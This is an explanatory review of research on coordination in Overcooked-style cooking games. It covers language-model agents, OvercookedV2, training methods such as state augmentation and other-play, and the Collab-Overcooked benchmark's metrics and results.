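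A model can do badly on these questions and still score well at Overcooked if few moments in a game depend on what the partner intends. The researchers picked situations where the partner matters, but in most ordinary moments a player can choose a useful action just by looking at what is in the pots. Misreading a partner hurts the score more in Hanabi, because players have to work out why their partner gave a particular hint. GPT-4-turbo scored 13.3 out of 25 in Hanabi, compared with about 24 for programs trained on the game. It scored 3 points less when the researchers removed a step in which it interpreted its partner's actions before choosing its own.

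ProAgent, a language-model agent from 2024, makes this kind of reasoning explicit in Overcooked. It describes the kitchen and its partner's behaviour in words, infers what the partner intends and revises its plan. It is slow because it calls the language model before each action, so *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* leaves it out of the games with people.

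Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination*, reduced the delay by splitting their agent into three parts. A larger model (GPT-3.5) interprets what the person says and replies, a smaller one (a version of Llama 2) chooses the next operation, and a script carries it out step by step. The person can speak during the game or pause it to type. If they ask for three chopped tomatoes and then say "one more", the agent has to interpret this as a request for another chopped tomato. Each command goes to both models at once, so the smaller one can act before the larger one has finished interpreting it.

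The researchers tested the agent in a more elaborate game, with chopping, deadlines and pots that can catch fire. Sixty volunteers, 15 on each of four maps, played with the full agent and with versions that lacked either the larger or the smaller model. On the map that separates the players, the full agent averaged 100 points, compared with 58 without the larger model and 33 without the smaller one. Without the smaller model, the agent took about four seconds to choose an operation after a command, compared with one second for the full agent.

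These results show that both models contribute, but they don't show how the agent would compare with other designs. The script is also essential. In a separate test without it, the smaller model had to choose every step itself, often got stuck and delivered nothing.

### Studies from 2026

The policy tree in *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* avoids the delay of calling a language model during play. Before the real games, GPT-4o writes two sets of if-then rules, one to predict what the partner will do and the other to choose an action based on that prediction. The rules then control the agent in trial games, and over ten rounds GPT-4o rewrites the ones that caused problems. The finished policy runs as ordinary code. For example, if a soup is ready and the rules predict that the partner will deliver it, the agent can fetch onions for the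 next pot.

The researchers compared the policy tree with eight older methods in games of 400 timesteps. The test partners came from one pool of six agents, including an imitation model. The table shows points per game for four of the methods, averaged over the two seats.

| Agent | Cramped Room | Asymmetric Advantages | Coordination Ring | Forced Coordination | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
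| Self-play | 156 | 171 | 116 | 21 | 33 |
| Fictitious co-play | 173 | 156 | 137 | 38 | 40 |
| ProAgent | 170 | 243 | 147 | 45 | 107 |
| Policy tree | 181 | 257 | 164 | 49 | 117 |

The researchers report a gain of 35.4% over the average of the eight older methods, but the gain over the strongest, a language-model agent called CausalPlan, is only about 6%. Better coordination may also not fully explain the large lead of ProAgent and the policy tree in Counter Circuit, a kitchen where players easily block each other. Both methods choose whole operations and use a script for the walking, whereas the self-play and fictitious co-play agents choose every step.

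The test partner also affected which version of the policy tree performed best. With artificial partners, a version whose action rules don't use the prediction about the partner scored slightly higher than the full version on three of the five layouts. With 20 volunteers, the full version had the highest average on all five. The researchers suggest that the prediction is less useful when the partner's actions are hard to interpret, as those of artificial agents can be.

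*Towards Foresighted AI Cooperators with LLM-driven Decision-Time Planning* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses language models with fewer than 10 billion parameters to simulate the rest of the game before each move. One copy of the model predicts the partner's next action, and another predicts the resulting state and reward. Both copies' prompts include examples from the games so far, so the predictions can adapt to a new partner without further training. The agent simulates ten futures for each possible action, choosing its own later moves at random, and picks the action with the highest total simulated reward.

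The model predicted the partner's action correctly 50% to 62% of the time, depending on the layout, compared with about 17% for random guessing. When the researchers replaced its predictions with random guesses, the agent's scores with the proxy human fell sharply. This drop is more direct evidence that anticipating the partner matters than a total score is. Simulating more futures also tended to help, but each additional simulation requires more calls to the model.

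With the proxy human, the agent scored 117 and 120 in the two seats of Counter Circuit, and 108 and 54 in Forced Coordination. It generally outscored ProAgent, but Jing and colleagues ran ProAgent on the same small model, so the result doesn't show how ProAgent would do with a stronger one. These scores and those of the policy tree, which relied on GPT-4o, aren't a good guide to what the strongest current models can do.

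*CollabBench* (2026) makes the partners more varied by simulating players with different personalities. The researchers gave several language models low, medium or high levels of the Big Five personality traits, recorded how they played and turned recurring patterns into player profiles, such as an anxious, indecisive player who sends messages often. A language-model judge then checked whether each player's reasoning fitted its profile and whether its actions fitted its reasoning.

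Scores in the cooking game were 23.1% lower with these players than in the standard version. An indecisive cook would slow down almost any team, so the drop doesn't mean that the agents coordinated 23% worse. The researchers also used the simulated players to train models, which were rewarded for making progress in the task and for suiting their partner's personality. Across the cooking game and a household game, the trained models scored 19.5% higher than the original ones on game performance and 24.4% higher on measures of helpfulness, trustfulness and empathy.

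### Why the scores are hard to compare

The same method can get very different scores in the same kitchen. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* reports scores of 96 and 93 for fictitious co-play in the two seats of Counter Circuit, but the method scored only 43 and 38 in the policy-tree experiments. The earlier team trained its own agents and tested them with the proxy human, while the later team used published agents where it could and tested them with several kinds of partner.

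Other comparisons mix different versions of the game. Agashe and colleagues list GPT-4-turbo next to hidden-utility self-play, for which they give the same figures as the original publication. GPT-4-turbo's figure is much lower in one seat of Asymmetric Advantages (180 against 300) and higher in one seat of Counter Circuit (140 against 107). GPT-4-turbo chose whole operations, while the hidden-utility agent chose single steps. Soups also always take 20 timesteps to cook in GPT-4-turbo's version, whereas the cooking time depends on the order in the hidden-utility version.

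Differences in game length also make scores hard to compare. Sarkar and colleagues count soups in 40-second games, while the policy-tree researchers count points over 400 timesteps. Converting soups to points, at 20 per soup, doesn't fix this, because the wait for the first soup takes up a larger share of a short game.

Evaluations also differ in how much they penalize slow decisions. In the game Liu and colleagues used, soups can burn while a slow model is still choosing an action. Agashe and colleagues acknowledge that their agents are too slow for real-time play, so their scores reflect the quality of the choices but not the effect of waiting for them.

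A chat channel changes the task because a person can ask for three chopped tomatoes, so the agent doesn't have to guess what they want. The policy-tree paper left the Hierarchical Language Agent out of its comparison for this reason, and because that agent's game has chopping, deadlines and fires, which the original kitchens lack.

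## OvercookedV2 and whether the original game tests coordination

A lower score with an unfamiliar partner doesn't prove that the players failed to coordinate, even when two studies use the same kitchen and scoring. The gap between self-play and cross-play can come from poor training, unfamiliar states or incompatible conventions, and Gessler and colleagues count only the last as a true coordination problem. They argue that most of the gap in the original kitchens comes from unfamiliar states, and conclude that the game is unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination.

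### The button game

Gessler and colleagues changed the cat-and-dog game described earlier so that Alice and Bob no longer have to agree on what the light means. Alice sees the animal and presses one of N buttons, and Bob sees a row of 2N light bulbs. If Alice presses button a (counting from 0), bulb 2a lights up for a cat and bulb 2a + 1 for a dog. An even-numbered bulb always means a cat, whichever button Alice pressed, so Bob can be right every time with any partner.

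The researchers trained ten pairs by self-play. Each agent did well with its training partner but failed with partners from other pairs. If one Alice always presses button 0, for example, the Bob who trained with her has seen only bulbs 0 and 1, so he hasn't learned how to respond to bulb 7. They also trained a Bob with an Alice who pressed buttons at random. He scored perfectly with every partner, simply because he had practised with all the bulbs.

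### State augmentation

To find out whether the same thing happens in the kitchens, the researchers trained ten agents by ordinary self-play and another ten with a method they call state augmentation. It works as follows:

1. Every pair of agents in the group plays several games together.
2. The program saves every tenth state of those games, including where the cooks stand, what they hold and what is in the pots.
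3. Each agent trains by self-play, but every game starts from a randomly chosen saved state.
4. The program empties the store and repeats the process, for ten rounds in total.

An agent may therefore start a game with plates on counters where it would never have put them, and must continue from there with a copy of itself. Both groups trained for the same number of timesteps. The table shows points per game.

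| Layout | Self-play: own copy | Self-play: cross-play | Gap | Augmented: own copy | Augmented: cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |

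Two of the kitchens had almost no gap to begin with. In Forced Coordination, some pairs of ordinary self-play agents from different runs delivered almost nothing, but every pair of augmented agents did well, so the gap nearly disappeared.

### Does the conclusion follow?

Gessler and colleagues write that state augmentation nearly closes the gap in all the layouts. That overstates the result for Coordination Ring, where the remaining 71 points are worth more than three soups. But the gap also understates how much the agents improved there. Their cross-play score doubled, but their self-play score rose too, because some of them found faster strategies worth around 300 points. The cause of the remaining gap is unclear. The faster strategies may be conventions that work only if both cooks use them, or the weaker agents may just slow down the stronger ones.

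Coordination Ring also shows that unfamiliar states and incompatible conventions are hard to separate. If one cook has learned to walk clockwise and the other anticlockwise, they soon meet face to face. Their conventions clash, and they are in a state that neither saw in training. An agent that has practised from such states can see which way its partner is heading and go the same way. One could equally call this better state coverage or learning to coordinate.

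Another weakness is that the ten augmented agents did not train independently. All ten practised from the same store of states, which reflects the habits of the whole group. If most cooks in the store are walking clockwise, all ten agents may drift towards doing the same. Gessler and colleagues say that shared conventions cannot form because two different agents never trained together, but the shared store could still produce them. The researchers tested the agents only with others from the same group. Pairing agents from two groups with separate stores would have been a stricter test.

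Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*. They closed most of the gap without sharing any states between runs. They used a standard algorithm that gives agents a bonus for keeping their choices random during training, and tried weights for this bonus of up to 0.5. The earlier Overcooked studies they knew of had used 0.1 at most. After training, the agents always took the action with the highest probability under their policy. As the bonus increased, cross-play scores approached self-play scores in all five original kitchens.

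This supports the practical conclusion that ordinary training can prepare agents for strangers in these kitchens, provided the strangers trained in the same way. It doesn't establish why the training works. Acting at random takes an agent into more states, as Gessler and colleagues would expect. But Forkel and colleagues prove that, in an idealised setting, a large enough bonus leads every run to the same policy, which never prefers one of several equivalent options. The bonus may therefore work by preventing arbitrary conventions.

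Being able to see everything isn't the only reason the original kitchens are easy. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which four agents start on the same square and must each reach a different goal. All of them see the whole grid, yet self-play agents scored 990 with their own copies and only 77 in cross-play. Agents that commit to a goal at the same moment can't first see what the others do, whereas cooks in a kitchen usually have time to react.

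Gessler and colleagues also limit their claim to partners that learned by the same method. They accept that the original game has been a challenging test when partners vary more in skill and strategy. When they played with the 2019 agents in the online demo, they could confuse the agents just by leaving plates on several counters, even in Cramped Room. The agents stood in corners or kept picking up and putting down the same onion. Their own self-play agents had almost no gap between self-play and cross-play scores in that kitchen, so a good cross-play score there is weak evidence of how well an agent will cope with people.

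### The rules of OvercookedV2

Gessler and colleagues designed OvercookedV2 so that cooks need information from each other. Each cook sees only the squares within a set distance, two in the main experiments. The game has several ingredients. It picks a recipe at random and shows it on an indicator that only a nearby cook can read. The cooks also start in random positions.

A correct dish earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20. After each correct delivery, the game picks the next recipe. The penalty stops the cook with the ingredients from scoring by ignoring its partner and alternating between the two possible recipes, because that strategy now earns nothing on average.

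Cooks can signal through their movements or by leaving objects on counters, but the meaning of these signals is arbitrary. Some kitchens also have a button that briefly displays the recipe but deducts points. In CoGrid's re-implementation of the game, *Overcooked V2*, pressing the button deducts 5 points and shows the recipe for 10 timesteps.

### Three families of layouts

The grounded coordination layouts include the button. Its signal is "grounded" because it shows the recipe itself, so the cooks don't have to agree on what it means. CoGrid's map of the simpler version has two rooms separated by a wall of counters and equipment. The left-hand cook can read the recipe but has only broccoli, which neither recipe uses. The right-hand cook has onions, tomatoes, plates, a pot and the serving point. This cook can't see into the other room but can see the button and the counters above and below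 it when standing next to the pot.

Suppose the recipe is tomato soup. If the left-hand cook presses the button, the right-hand cook makes the correct soup and the team earns 20 − 5 = 15 points. The left-hand cook can instead leave a piece of broccoli on the lower counter, which carries no penalty. If both cooks have learned that this means tomato, the team earns the full 20 points, so self-play rewards them for inventing such a code.

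If a cook from another run has learned that broccoli on the lower counter means onion, it makes onion soup and the team loses 20 points. The recipe stays the same until someone delivers the correct soup, so the pair can keep repeating the mistake. Pressing the button is the safe choice for strangers, like removing the wall in the cat-and-dog game.

The test-time protocol formation layouts have no button, but the cooks receive a signal when a delivery is correct. No code chosen before the game will work with every partner, so strangers have to work one out as they play. For example, the left-hand cook might put broccoli on the upper counter, and the right-hand cook might guess that it means onion. They can keep using this code if the delivery succeeds, or the right-hand cook can try the opposite meaning next time if it fails.

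The demo cook layouts have neither the button nor the delivery signal. The cook who knows the recipe can reveal it by carrying the right ingredient to the pot, and the other cook has to infer the recipe from that. CoGrid doesn't penalise wrong dishes in these layouts, but Gessler and colleagues did, so scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable.

### Other-play

Other-play, one of the methods Gessler and colleagues tested, is meant to stop agents from learning arbitrary conventions. Forkel and colleagues explain it with a small game in which two players choose at the same time and both receive the number in the table.

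| | Partner chooses A | Partner chooses B | Partner chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Choose A** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Choose B** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Choose C** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In self-play, each pair settles on A or B and earns 2 points. Players from different runs match only half the time, so they average 0 and would do better to choose C.

Swapping the names of A and B changes nothing about this game. Such a relabelling is called a symmetry. Other-play draws a random symmetry for each player in every training game and applies it to what that player sees and does. If Φ is the set of symmetries (including the one that changes nothing), the quantity to maximise is

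J_OP(π₁, π₂) = E[J(φ₁(π₁), φ₂(π₂))], with φ₁ and φ₂ drawn independently from Φ.

A pair that always chooses A now earns 2 points in half of the training games and loses 2 in the other half. Choosing C earns 1 point every time, so the players learn to choose C.

In OvercookedV2, Gessler and colleagues swapped the two recipe ingredients, so one cook might see onions where the other sees tomatoes. A code such as "broccoli on the lower counter means tomato" fails in half of the training games. The button still works because the labels each cook sees for the recipe match the labels that cook sees for the ingredients.

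The designer has to know the symmetries in advance, and they differ between layouts. For example, in a kitchen whose top half mirrors its bottom half, up and down may also be interchangeable. If the designer leaves out a symmetry, agents can still base conventions on it. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) presents a method for learning symmetries by interacting with the game, but the method's success depends heavily on the policies used to find them.

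### Results on the new layouts

The researchers trained ten agents with each method on each layout. The first column of numbers shows the scores of self-play agents paired with copies of themselves, and the other columns show cross-play scores.

| Layout | Self-play, own copy | Self-play | State augmentation | Other-play | Fictitious co-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded coordination, simple | 154 | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
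| Grounded coordination, ring | 164 | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 |
| Test-time protocol, simple | 145 | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Test-time protocol, wide | 194 | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 |
| Demo cook, simple | 172 | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |
| Demo cook, wide | about 180 | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 |

In the simple grounded layout, self-play agents scored 154 points with their training partners but −55 with unfamiliar ones, which is worse than if they had stood still. Scores varied widely between pairs (standard deviation 124), probably because some unfamiliar partners happened to use the same signals. The researchers watched the games and saw self-play agents signal by putting an ingredient on the middle counter. Unfamiliar partners either stalled or kept delivering the wrong dish.

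State augmentation helped much less than in the original kitchens, except in the simple demo cook layout. Gessler and colleagues take this as evidence that familiarity with more states isn't enough in the new game. This is probably right, but the test is somewhat weaker than in the original game because the agents now have a memory, which starts empty in every game. A saved state restores the kitchen but not what the agents had seen before, so they don't practise in quite the situations they will meet with an unfamiliar partner.

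Other-play avoided the worst losses but rarely produced useful teamwork. In the simple grounded layout, other-play agents scored 122 with copies of themselves and 4 with agents from other training runs, so they apparently still relied on habits from their own training. Off-belief learning trains agents to interpret a partner's actions without assuming a shared code. Gessler and colleagues expect that it would teach agents to use the button, but they did not test it.

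More randomness during training may not solve the problem either, because pressing the button loses points. In Forkel and colleagues' version of the cat-and-dog game, agents with a large enough randomness bonus learned to reveal the animal when the penalty for doing so was 3 points. When the penalty was 8, they gave up on the guess and took a small guaranteed reward, even though revealing the animal would have earned more with a reliable partner. Bob made too many random mistakes during training for revealing the animal to be worth the larger penalty.

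Fictitious co-play had the best cross-play scores in the first four layouts, but its highest score, 46, is worth little more than two correct dishes. The gap alone is also a poor measure of success. In the simple grounded layout, the gap was only 22 points for fictitious co-play, compared with 210 for self-play, partly because fictitious co-play agents scored just 64 with their own copies. The researchers used eight self-play agents and three saved versions of each as training partners, and suggest that a larger pool might help.

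### Evidence from 2026

Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, examined both versions of the game without using cross-play. They measured whether one cook's observations and past actions help predict the other cook's next action, beyond what the other cook's own observations and past actions predict. This was true in only one of the five original layouts, but in nine of the 11 OvercookedV2 layouts they tested. The new game therefore seems to make cooks depend on information their partners hold.

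Agents with a memory did not score significantly higher than agents without one in any of the 11 layouts. This is surprising, since Gessler and colleagues added the memory so that cooks could remember the recipe. Agents that train together may not need a memory, because they can leave the information in view, for example as an object on a counter. They also settle on their codes during training, so they don't need to work out a stranger's code from earlier deliveries. The standard training algorithms may instead make poor use of memory, since Tessera and colleagues found no significant benefit from it in Hanabi either.

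A newer method, MATE, has raised cross-play scores in the simple demo cook layout. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues based it on other-play and on how people follow each other's gaze (*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, 2026). Each agent's neural network gives some parts of the image more weight than others. MATE passes a map of these weights to the partner and trains each agent to focus on the objects its partner is about to focus on. The table compares cross-play scores in this layout.

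| Method | Gessler and colleagues | Benintendi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 36 | 104 |
| Other-play | 47 | 117 |
| Large randomness bonus | not tested | 125 |
| MATE | not tested | 132 |

The older methods improved between the two studies by much more than MATE's lead over them. Benintendi and colleagues attribute other-play's gain to a change in what the agents see. The earlier study placed each agent's view at its position on a map of the whole kitchen, while the new one centres the view on the agent. With the old format, agents formed extra conventions based on fixed positions, which swapping the ingredients did not prevent. The same change probably explains much of the improvement in self-play, though the studies also differ in other ways.

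MATE's lead over the randomness bonus (132 ± 3 against 125 ± 14) is small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. MATE also gives the agents an extra channel of information. It shares only the part of the map that the receiving cook can see, so it doesn't reveal the recipe directly, but a person or an ordinary agent would have no such map to send. The researchers tested MATE on only one OvercookedV2 layout, where state augmentation had already raised the cross-play score from 36 to 112. The test-time protocol layouts, where cooks must work out a code as they play, would be a harder test.

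## Collab-Overcooked, where two language-model cooks must ask each other for help

The cooks in *Collab-Overcooked* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) can talk to each other, unlike those in OvercookedV2, so one can ask the other for a sliced pumpkin. The first cook still has to notice that it needs help and ask for the right thing at the right moment, and the other has to act on the request.

Collab-Overcooked tests language-model agents, and neither cook can finish a dish alone. Sun and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks, such as CuisineWorld, because one agent can do many of the tasks without help. They also object to using the share of completed tasks as the only measure of collaboration, since it doesn't show where a team went wrong.

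### Two halves of a kitchen

The map follows Forced Coordination, the original layout in which a counter separates the cooks. One cook, Alice, has the ingredients, the plates, a chopping board and a blender. The other, Bob, has a pot, an oven and the serving point. Both can see the state of the whole kitchen, but only Bob has the recipe, so he has to tell Alice what to prepare. Each action is a whole operation, such as picking up an apple from the dispenser, and the cooks never get in each other's way.

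Collab-Overcooked has 30 dishes in six levels of difficulty. The five dishes in each level follow the same steps with different ingredients, so a model's familiarity with one ingredient matters less. A level 1 dish, such as a boiled egg, takes at least seven actions, two of them by Alice. A level 6 dish, such as a patty made from potato, carrot and onion, takes at least 34, about half of them by Alice. The team has to deliver the dish within 1.5 times the shortest possible time. If it delivers the wrong food, the food disappears, which often ruins the attempt.

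Before acting, each cook's language model receives a prompt of about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) containing the rules, the state of the kitchen, the conversation so far and a record of earlier actions and mistakes. The model writes a short analysis, a plan and, to ask for help, a message. A message starts a conversation in which the cooks take turns until they finish or reach a limit, and then they make their plans. A rule-based checker rejects impossible actions and returns an error, and the model tries again.

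### Making a pumpkin soup

The recipe for Baked Pumpkin Soup, a level 3 dish, has four steps: cut a pumpkin into slices, bake the slices for three timesteps, cook them in the pot for another three, then fill a plate with the soup and deliver it. The first step sounds like a single job, but Bob can't reach the pumpkins or the chopping board. He has to turn it into five actions for Alice:

1. Pick up a pumpkin.
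2. Put it on the chopping board.
3. Cut it.
4. Pick up the slices.
5. Put them on the counter.

Bob writes each of these as a formal request that names the action, and adds a message in ordinary language. If Alice agrees, she copies the actions into her own plan. Once the slices are on the counter, Bob picks them up, puts them in the oven and bakes them. Meanwhile, Alice can fetch a plate and put it on the counter, but Bob should ask her to, because she doesn't have the recipe. Bob then moves the baked slices to the pot, cooks them, picks up the plate, fills it and delivers the soup. In the ideal run, Alice takes seven actions and Bob takes nine.

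In real games, the agents sometimes make mistakes. In one game that Sun and colleagues describe, the model DeepSeek-V3 was making a pumpkin and chickpea stew. Bob's message asked Alice to pick up the pumpkin and cut it on the board, but his formal request included only the cutting. Alice noticed that the pumpkin had to go on the board first and added the missing action. In another game, Bob asked for a cauliflower, but Alice failed to get it because she called the dispenser "dispenser" instead of "ingredient_dispenser", the name the game used.

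The researchers count the first case as a failure to ask correctly and the second as a failure to respond. But a person would have understood Bob's message about the pumpkin, and Alice did understand the request for the cauliflower. Some errors in both categories are therefore mistakes in spelling out actions for the game, and they are weak evidence of whether a model can cooperate.

### How the scores work

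For each dish, Sun and colleagues wrote out by hand the best sequence of actions for each cook, or several sequences if the order can vary. The Trajectory Efficiency Score compares what a cook did with this reference sequence:

TES(h) = (1 + β²)D / (m + β²n)

h is the cook's history of actions, n is the number of actions in it, and m is the number in the reference sequence. D is the number of reference actions the cook has completed in order, counting from the first one. If there are several reference sequences, the cook gets the highest of the scores. The weight β controls how much extra actions reduce the score, and the researchers set it to 0.95.

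Suppose the reference sequence has five actions and the cook has taken eight, which include the first four of the five in the right order. The score is

(1 + 0.9025) × 4 / (5 + 0.9025 × 8) = 7.61 / 12.22 ≈ 0.62

A cook who took exactly the five reference actions would score 1. The exact value of the weight β hardly matters here, since β = 1 would also give about 0.62.

The score is stricter than it looks because it must count from the first action. In one of the researchers' examples, a cook should chop some tofu, pick it up and put it on the counter. The cook chops the tofu but then picks up an egg and puts that on the counter. ROUGE-L, a common measure of how well two sequences match, gives 0.8 because four of the five actions appear in the right order. The Trajectory Efficiency Score is 0.6, because putting something on the counter earns no credit until the cook has picked up the tofu.

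To judge a single action a, the incremental version of the score measures the change it makes:

ITES(a, h) = TES(h followed by a) − TES(h)

If the cook in the first example now takes the fifth reference action, the score rises from 0.62 to 0.72, so the incremental score is about +0.10. If the cook instead takes a useless action, the score falls to 0.58, so the incremental score is about −0.04.

Three measures of the team build on these two formulas. Progress Completeness is the average of the cooks' scores at the end of the game, where K is the number of cooks:

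PC = (1/K) Σ TES(hₖ)

Collab-Overcooked gives partial credit to a team that runs out of time and deducts some credit from a team that delivers the dish after many pointless actions.

Initiating Capability is the share of the necessary requests that a cook gets right, and Responding Capability is the share of the necessary responses:

IC = (1/N) Σ 1[ITES(requestᵢ, h) > 0]

RC = (1/N) Σ 1[ITES(responseᵢ, h) > 0]

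N is the number of times the dish requires one cook to help the other, and h is the history of the cook who is asked to help. 1[…] equals 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise. A request is correct if carrying it out would move the helper forward along the reference sequence, and a response is correct if the action the helper chose does so.

### Results for models and people

The published version, from November 2025, tests 13 models. Sun and colleagues conclude that the models understand the goal well but are poor at active collaboration and continuous adaptation. An earlier preprint gives detailed scores for ten models and adds DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, to some of the comparisons. The same model plays both cooks, which is called self-play in work on language models.

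The table shows figures from the preprint for two of the best models and for people who had ten seconds per timestep to talk and choose an action. "Delivered" is the share of games in which the team delivered the right dish in time.

| Level | Fewest actions needed | GPT-4o: delivered | DeepSeek-V3: delivered | People: delivered | GPT-4o: Progress Completeness | People: Progress Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
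| 1 | 7 | 94% | 88% | 100% | 86 | 97 |
| 2 | 10 | 86% | 76% | 100% | 85 | 94 |
| 3 | 16 | 68% | 56% | 90% | 77 | 92 |
| 4 | 17 | 34% | 22% | 100% | 44 | 93 |
| 5 | 27 | 2% | 4% | 90% | 29 | 89 |
| 6 | 34 | 4% | 6% | 90% | 22 | 86 |

Each model played every dish ten times, so one delivery counts for 2 percentage points, and the differences between GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 at the last two levels amount to a single game. DeepSeek-R1 did best overall, but it also got much worse as the dishes became harder, and it used 18.6 times as many tokens as GPT-4o. The smallest models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, delivered at most 8% of the dishes even at level 1.

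Only a small part of the decline comes from longer tasks offering more chances to make a mistake. If GPT-4o had made mistakes at the same rate per action as at level 1, it would still have delivered about 74% of the level 6 dishes. Its success rate also halves between levels 3 and 4, although the shortest solution grows by only one action. Level 4 is the first level with two ingredients, so Bob has to remember which one Alice has already prepared and ask for the other. This may be harder for the models than carrying out many steps with one pumpkin.

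The time limit also affects results. When the researchers allowed only the shortest possible time, GPT-4o failed most of the dishes. But raising the limit from 1.5 to 2 times the shortest time barely improved Llama 3.1-70B's results on the harder dishes, so time was probably not its main problem there.

Progress Completeness is useful when almost every team fails. At level 5, Llama 3.1-70B delivered no dishes and GPT-4o delivered 2% of them, but their Progress Completeness scores were similar (30 and 29).

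The human results come from ten volunteers in five pairs. Each pair played two randomly chosen dishes per level, so a success rate of 90% means one failure in ten games. With 20 seconds per timestep, they failed once in 60 games. With less time, they took more unnecessary actions, which lowered Progress Completeness, but they usually recovered in time to deliver the dish.

People had some advantages over the models. They spoke aloud, and the clock stopped once they had said what they wanted to do, so they lost no time entering the action. They also played at least 12 games each and could learn from one to the next. The dishes in a level all follow the same steps, so remembering the first makes the second easier. Sun and colleagues attribute the human lead to this kind of learning, and note that their agents' simple memory only records past actions. The comparison shows that the tasks are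 well within people's abilities, but not whether people did better because they cooperated better or because they learned the game faster.

### Asking and responding

Most models with at least 14 billion parameters were better at responding to requests than at making them. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the models' training in following instructions, and they call asking the main bottleneck.

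The two jobs are not equally hard, however. Bob has to read the recipe, work out how far the dish has progressed, decide what he can't do himself and break it down into actions for Alice. Alice mostly needs to copy those actions. A model could be equally good at giving and receiving help and still score higher as Alice. The difference seems small for people, whose two scores were never more than five points apart, but they scored about 80 or higher on both measures, which leaves less room for a gap.

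The two measures also depend on each other. If Bob asks for the wrong thing and Alice does exactly what he asked, the request and the response both count as failures. Sun and colleagues found that bad requests often led to failed responses, so some of the failures counted against the responder come from the request.

To find out where the requests go wrong, the researchers looked at the five actions Alice performs in the first step of a level 3 recipe, like those for the pumpkin. For each action, they took five situations from recorded games and gave each of four models 20 attempts per situation. All four models asked reliably for the first action but did worse on the later ones. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-70B increasingly asked for something too early or asked again for something Alice had already done.

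One possible reason is that the recipe lists only "cut a pumpkin into slices", so Bob has to work out the five actions. The researchers rewrote the recipes so that each line described one action. The models still got worse from one action to the next, so a failure to break down the recipe can't be the whole explanation.

In a third experiment, the researchers moved the later actions, one at a time, to the front of the recipe. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-70B handled each about as well as the original first action, and the decline largely disappeared, so the later actions are not harder in themselves. Sun and colleagues suggest that training on text has made the models better at the beginning of a sequence, or that the models lose track of the task as it goes on. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, because the first step is at the beginning of the sequence and also has no earlier progress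 to track. The premature and repeated requests fit the second explanation better, since a model that kept track of what Alice had finished would have no reason to ask for it again.

The researchers also examined attention, the internal weights that determine how much each part of the prompt influences the model's next word. When two sizes of Qwen2.5 made a bad request, they tended to give more weight to the recipe and less to the rules for collaborating than when they made a good one. The researchers then adjusted the weights to resemble those in successful cases and regenerated the answers. Performance on the failed cases improved by 35% to 64%, and most of the successful answers stayed correct. This is good evidence that attention contributes to the failures. Sun and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from training on single-agent tasks, but they didn't test this.

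### What the reference sequences miss

Because the measures depend on hand-written sequences, a team that finds a sensible plan outside the list loses points. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could list every good plan in a more complex game, but consider it feasible for their 30 dishes.

Even the pumpkin soup has this problem. It has only one reference sequence, in which Alice prepares the pumpkin and then fetches the plate. If she fetches the plate first, the team can still make the same soup with the same 16 actions, though baking starts a little later. But Alice gets credit only for the five pumpkin actions, because the plate comes after the pumpkin in the reference sequence. Her score is 5/7, or about 0.71. If Bob's actions match the reference exactly, Progress Completeness is 0.86.

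The effect on Initiating Capability is stranger, because a request for the plate at the start counts as wrong even though the team will need the plate and Alice has to fetch it at some point. Asking for it first is arguably less efficient, since Bob has to wait longer for the pumpkin, but this slight delay counts against the score as much as a useless action would. The measure therefore combines whether Bob asked for something useful with whether he asked for it in the best order.

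The success rate doesn't have this weakness, because any plan that delivers the right dish in time counts. The collapse in success rate from level 1 to level 6 is therefore stronger evidence than the exact values of the other measures. But the test combined each model with one fairly simple agent program, and Sun and colleagues say better memory and reflection could improve the results.

*TandemBench* (2026) replaces the hand-written sequences with a computer search. It uses 200 situations, drawn from the 30 dishes, in which the order of two jobs or the place where the cooks hand something over affects how quickly the team can finish. For each situation, it runs alternative plans for the whole team and uses an exact search to find the best possible result, so plans can be graded by how much slower they are than the best. However, the model judges plans for the whole team, which is a different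 skill from noticing during a game that it needs help and asking for it.

### Newer models and easier kitchens

The models in the preprint date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The results for newer models come from games with different rules. In DuoCook, for example, Jiao and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra completed 58% of the orders on maps that separate the cooks, but it controlled both cooks, so neither had to ask the other for help.

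*Theory of Scene* (2026) uses the Collab-Overcooked recipes in an open kitchen. Both cooks have the recipe and can reach everything, but neither can make formal requests. Only one cook can use a given piece of equipment at a time, so they have to avoid choosing the same job. With every method tested, the cooks delivered the dish in almost every game, so the researchers compared the methods by counting the dishes each team made in 50 timesteps.

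The open kitchen removes the need to ask for help, but the two studies also differ in their agents and time limits. Comparing them therefore does not establish that this need caused the failures in the original benchmark. In an open kitchen, a dish can also reach the serving point even if one cook contributes nothing.

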